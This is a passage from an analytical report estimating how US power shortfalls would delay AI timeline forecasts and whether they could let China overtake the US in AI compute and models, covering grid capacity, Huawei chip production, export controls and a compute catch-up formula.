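*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, gives each author's forecast for the automated coder. The forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. The table applies the three delays to the median forecasts, assuming that the automated coder depends on effective compute in the same way as time horizons do.

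| Forecaster | Median for the automated coder | With the net shortfall | With the gross shortfall | With no new power from 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | November 2027 | December 2027–February 2028 | May 2028–February 2029 | May–August 2028 |
| Halstead | January 2029 | February–April 2029 | July 2029–April 2030 | September 2030–October 2031 |
| Lifland | January 2030 | February–April 2030 | July 2030–April 2031 | November 2032–November 2034 |

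The shortfall delays in Kokotajlo's row are too long because much of the shortfall would build up after his date. Morgan Stanley reports that developers are particularly worried about power in 2027 and 2028.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are 26 months apart. The net shortfall would delay either date by about 10% of that gap, and the gross shortfall by roughly 25% to 60%. Only the halt could cause a delay longer than 26 months, and it would clearly do so only on Lifland's timeline.

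Each forecaster is also very uncertain about the date. Kokotajlo's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile runs from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to 2070. These forecasts change quickly too. The AI Futures Project reported that in early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. That change is bigger than the longest delay from the gross shortfall.

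The choice of model can matter more than any of the three shortfalls. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper's own model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development around 2032. The AI Futures team has since added two methods that don't use time horizons, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and one on revenue. To the team's surprise, all three methods gave similar dates, which makes a 20-year error from that parameter less likely.

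The newest forecasts are earlier still. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At this milestone, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, gave only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The methods in the November update give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028.

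If they are right, a power shortage has little time to affect this milestone. Even the complete halt would delay a milestone due in July 2027 by only three to five months. METR's finding of no major obstacles at Anthropic also covers only the next 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the evaluation.

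Others expect slower progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam goes further and argues that the gap between such forecasts and AI's performance on real work is growing. If he is right, the important milestones will come later than AI Futures expects, and a shortage that keeps slowing compute growth would delay them by years. A power shortage therefore adds the most delay to forecasts in which advanced AI already arrives late.

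## Whether a US power shortfall would hand the lead to China

China adds roughly ten times as much generating capacity each year as the United States, so a power shortage that keeps US chips switched off might not affect Chinese AI developers. The US delay could then give China the lead, but only if China has enough usable power and enough chips to run on it.

### The two grids

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to government data in Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026). The China Electricity Council, an industry body, counted 550 GW, up 26.2% from 2024, in a statement reposted as Webull's *China Telecommunication Union*. That growth rate implies that China added 430–436 GW in 2024, depending on which 2025 count is used.

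The US added 53 GW of generating capacity in 2025, and developers plan to add 86 GW in 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The 86 GW may be too optimistic, because additions in 2025 fell 10 GW short of the agency's forecast. It had expected 63 GW, up from 48.6 GW in 2024, according to Renewables Now's *Solar, battery storage to lead new US generating capacity additions in 2025*.

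| | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity added in 2024 | 430–436 GW | 48.6 GW |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW |
| Electricity in 2025 | 10,368 TWh used | about 4,500 TWh generated |

The Chinese electricity figure comes from S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The US figure is inferred from Particle News' *Wind and Solar Supplied 17% of U.S. Power in 2025*, which puts wind and solar output at 853 TWh, or 19% of the total when rooftop panels are included. China's consumption grew by 5% in 2025, or about 490 TWh, nearly three times what all US data centers used in 2023.

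Most of the 543 GW of capacity China added in 2025 was solar (315 GW) or wind (119 GW), which produce far less than their rated power. At the end of 2025 the two made up 47.3% of the country's capacity but supplied only 22% of its electricity that year, according to China's State Council. A gigawatt of wind or solar therefore produced about a third as much electricity as a gigawatt of anything else. At those rates, the 543 GW would produce about 110 GW on average. Even excluding wind and solar, China added about 109 GW of capacity, twice the US total from all sources.

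For a data center that runs day and night, what plants can supply in the worst hours matters more than their average output. China's 2025 additions come to roughly 170 GW of dependable capacity under the peak-demand weights that CSIS uses for US plants. Planned US additions for 2026 come to about 15 GW, plus what 24 GW of new batteries can supply for a few hours. The Chinese figure is rough because China's demand peaks at different times and it runs its plants differently.

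Spare capacity is harder to compare. CSIS found effectively none in the US at peak, and the 76 GW in the Duke study is available only if data centers switch off when the grid is under stress. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) puts China's total capacity at 3,890 GW, including 1,200 GW of solar and 640 GW of wind. Applying the CSIS weights reduces this to about 2,000 GW, while average consumption is about 1,180 GW. Not all of the difference is spare, because demand on a hot afternoon is well above average, but even a 5% reserve would be 100 GW.

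Location also limits how much of this power data centers can use. Much of China's wind and solar power is in the west and north, and its west-to-east transmission lines can carry 340 GW, according to China Services Info's *China records historic green power shift*. Training runs can avoid that limit because they don't have to be near their users, and Huawei has built a large AI site in Inner Mongolia.

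AI needs very little of China's electricity. China has about 11% of the world's AI computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. If the world total was 30 GW at the end of 2025, China's share was just over 3 GW. Quadrupling that share would take about 10 GW more, whereas China's average electricity consumption rose by 56 GW in 2025.

### The argument from plentiful power

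A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong post about Huawei's AI systems, thinks China has a very serious chance of overtaking the US in both compute and frontier AI after 2030. The commenter expects US power shortages to get worse by then, and thinks China might be able to make extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips.

China has a modest record of building AI capacity. If power were the only scarce input, it would already be building more than the US. Workers began clearing land for Huawei's Inner Mongolia site in October 2023, and by August 2026 it had 170 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Colossus 2 in Memphis reached over five times as much in less than half the time, even though the US is said to be short of electricity.

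Epoch AI also uses a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for the area around the Huawei site. If that figure is right, about a quarter of the racks are empty. A chip shortage could explain this, but so could weak demand or ordinary delays between construction and installation.

### China's own chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. Each Ascend is much weaker, so Huawei's output would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's that of 23 million. Huawei's total is under 4% of Nvidia's, and would be 6% at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals that most favor Huawei. Huawei's best chip does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022.

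The main limit is high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would stop being the bottleneck once it expanded. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is only starting to mass-produce this memory. Epoch AI thinks domestic supply is enough for only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Another 750,000 use slower memory, 430,000 mostly use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. The stockpile should run out in 2026.

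Production is also slow. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does.

With only Chinese memory, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Epoch AI considered two ways Huawei might make more. If it smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach 11% of Nvidia's 2028 output. If Chinese memory production grew 18-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is still only 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

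The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further and claims that Huawei would make less than half of Nvidia's output in 2027 even if it increased production a hundredfold by then. That is too strong on Epoch's figures, because a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to everything Nvidia might make in 2028. The claim would hold only for the small part of Huawei's output that uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

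### What extra power can and cannot replace

Huawei's Ascend chips use far more electricity for the same computation. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.8 at OpenAI's site in Abilene. Newer Huawei chips may not narrow the gap. Epoch AI's projection for a building planned for February 2028 with Ascend 950 chips implies about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

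Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system combines 384 chips, delivers around 300 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and draws 559 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend AI chip ecosystem scales*. It uses only about a quarter more power per FLOP than a set of H100s with their supporting equipment, so most of Huawei's power disadvantage is against Blackwell and later chips.

China has ample power to make up for this inefficiency. At 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and a 1.4 ratio of facility power to IT power, Huawei's whole output for 2026 would need about 2.6 GW. The same computation at Abilene's efficiency would need 1 GW. The extra 1.6 GW is about 3% of the 56 GW by which China's average consumption grows each year.

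Matching Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents with Ascend chips would take about 68 GW. China could plausibly supply that much power within a few years, but it would also need 39 million chips a year instead of 1.5 million. More power plants would not increase China's computing capacity once all its chips have power.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly plans to fill a 1 GW data center in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips. Existing inventory could not supply it, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. If the 1 GW is facility power, the site would need about 580,000 Ascend chips, well over a third of Huawei's production in 2026.

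Huawei's software is another limit, because it determines how much of a chip's rated speed developers can use. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a run. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. There are signs of progress, though. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

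### Export controls and H200 sales

Since 2022 the US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 it began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200 there, a chip that computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what US customers bought, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the chips faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the US, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The US still bars Nvidia from selling Blackwell or Rubin chips to China.

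According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China*, Nvidia sold China only $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November the company announced that it had stopped these shipments. It gave no reason, and nobody outside the company knows whether the halt is permanent. The chief executive who had argued most vocally for selling to China had left the previous week, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

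China's government had been blocking most deliveries anyway, to encourage companies to buy domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong would equal two thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. At $30,000 each, roughly the 2024 price of an H100, they would be worth $18 billion, so Nvidia can't have booked most of them as sales in that quarter. The Council on Foreign Relations had warned that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, but far fewer have been delivered.

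Smuggling has mattered more than licensed sales. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Researchers have found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest the developers trained them on Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

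Chinese companies can also rent banned chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US issued an interim rule to stop this, which the president of Tencent said "sets everyone back in China." The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), which cites other outlets. At about $40,000 per Blackwell chip, that revenue would correspond to 3 to 4 million H100-equivalents, more than three times Huawei's annual output. This chip estimate is probably high, because some of the revenue comes from networking equipment. But it suggests that access to data centers abroad may matter more to Chinese developers than all the chips Huawei makes.

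A US power shortage could weaken the case for these controls. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers chip production a binding limit on the AI buildout in 2026, so a US developer could have used any chip that goes to China. If US sites lacked the power to run their chips, sales to China would no longer deprive US developers of chips they could use, and Nvidia would have a strong reason to ask for permission to sell them. Morgan Stanley's net shortfall of 43 GW would leave about 43 million H100-equivalents without power by the end of 2028. A tenth of those would be more than Huawei is likely to make in three years. Such sales may be the most direct way for a US power shortage to help China, but the US government would have to approve them.

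### Shares of the world's AI compute

According to Epoch AI, the US had about three quarters of the world's AI computing power in May 2025 and China had 15%, a fivefold US advantage. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that Epoch's figures for large Chinese computing clusters are lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses a newer method and puts China's share lower. Using customs records and production data, it finds that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips made there, which is a 7.2-fold US advantage. The lower figure doesn't show that China fell behind, because one estimate counts clusters and the other counts chips.

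A third calculation falls between them. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's total, the country had about 2 million at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, which would make China's share about 12%. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million, while Chinese developers share a similar amount, plus whatever they rent abroad.

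### The gap between leading models

The US lead in models is much smaller than its lead in compute. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the US, and that the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14. It also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

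These lags depend on how one measures them. Developers release models months apart, so a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier US model's score exactly. One can compare it with the next US model above or below it, but scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends fitting smooth trends to both countries' scores and measuring the distance between them. For example, the open-weight gap averaged 8 points. At the index's usual rise of 14 to 15 points a year, that is a lag of more than six months, not four.

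Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a Stanford finding that the top US and Chinese models are 2.7% apart. That gap can be consistent with a lag of several months, because a percentage difference in scores doesn't convert directly into time.

World compute is growing 2.6-fold a year, so China's fivefold disadvantage amounts to 20 months. If capabilities depended only on research compute, as in the simplest version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, Chinese models would trail by about that long. They actually trail by about a third of that, so Chinese developers must be gaining from something other than the compute in their country.

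### How long catching up in compute would take

Suppose the US has R times as much AI compute as China, and the two countries' compute grows by factors of g_US and g_China each year. After t years, the US advantage is

R × (g_US ÷ g_China)ᵗ

China catches up when this equals 1. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

catch-up time in years = ln R ÷ (ln g_China − ln g_US)

If the US starts with five times China's compute (R = 5), US compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year and Chinese compute grows 2.2-fold a year, China would catch up in about 4.2 years. The table shows how this estimate varies when one input is changed at a time.

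| US advantage, R | US growth per year | Chinese growth per year | Years until China catches up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 4.2 |
| 7.2 | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1.26-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2-fold | 2.2-fold | 17 |
| 5 | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 13 |
| 5 | 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold | Never |

The size of today's advantage has little effect on the result. The growth rates matter far more, because the formula divides by the difference between their logarithms, and that difference is very small when the rates are close.

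Compute growth of 1.5-fold a year is very low for the US. Chips become 26–40% more efficient each year, so power for AI would need to grow by only 7–19% a year, or less than 4 GW in the first year from a base of about 20 GW. Morgan Stanley's October figures still leave about 73 GW of new US capacity over 2026–28 after the net shortfall. If 75–100% of it goes to AI, US compute grows 2- to 2.3-fold a year. The 4.2-year figure therefore applies to a case in which the US adds almost no new power.

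Growth of 2.2-fold a year is too high for China unless it gets many more foreign chips. It had 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and would have to add about 19 million by the end of 2028. Huawei is on course to make roughly 3 million in that time. Its Chinese competitors might add about another million if they use their share of the domestic memory as well as Huawei does. China's compute would then grow 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year, no faster than US compute would if the US almost stopped adding power.

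China's compute could grow faster toward 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 alone could more than double the country's stock, to perhaps 20–30 million H100-equivalents. US data centers had about 12.5 million at the end of 2025. If they got no new power after that and only replaced old chips, their compute would still grow 1.26-fold a year, reaching about 40 million by the end of 2030. But China's stock would then be growing much faster, and could pass that of the US if the power shortfall lasted a few more years. That supports the LessWrong commenter's choice of the years after 2030, even though Epoch doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines by then.

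### What the formula leaves out

Copying could bring Chinese models level with US ones long before China has as much compute as the US. Developers learn from published papers and released models, and they can avoid experiments that others have already shown to fail. This probably explains part of why China lags by seven months in models but 20 months in compute.

The net shortfall would delay US developers by at most about three months, which is less than their seven-month lead over China. The gross shortfall would delay them by 6 to 15 months, enough to erase most or all of the lead if Chinese developers kept their current pace. But part of that pace comes from following the US. If US developers discovered new methods more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would need to run more experiments of their own as they neared the frontier. The gross shortfall could plausibly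 bring the two countries level. To move clearly ahead, Chinese developers would have to make the next advances themselves, and they lack the research compute for that.

Open-weight models reduce either country's lead. A US developer can build on a Chinese open model as easily as a Chinese developer can, so China would have trouble keeping a lead that came from models it gives away. China could keep its lead if it stopped releasing its best models.

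The formula also counts compute by location, but a US power shortage would affect US sites more than US companies. Five US companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including chips located abroad. If building abroad let US-owned compute keep doubling each year instead of growing 1.5-fold, the catch-up time would rise from 4.2 to 17 years. However, counting by owner understates the compute Chinese companies can use, because the estimates for China in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* exclude smuggled chips, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are counted under their owners.

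China has a better chance of leading in the use of AI than in frontier models. Running a model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it computes, and Huawei is less far behind in memory speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's. The total supply would still be small, at about 3% of Nvidia's bandwidth in 2028. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips have started to run popular models for users.

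A US power shortage could help China even if it left the frontier unchanged. US developers short of power would probably keep their research going and serve fewer customers, and some of those customers would turn to cheap Chinese models. They could run the open ones in any country with spare chips and electricity. So far, China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue understates how widely people use models that anyone can download for free, but it also pays for the next generation of chips.
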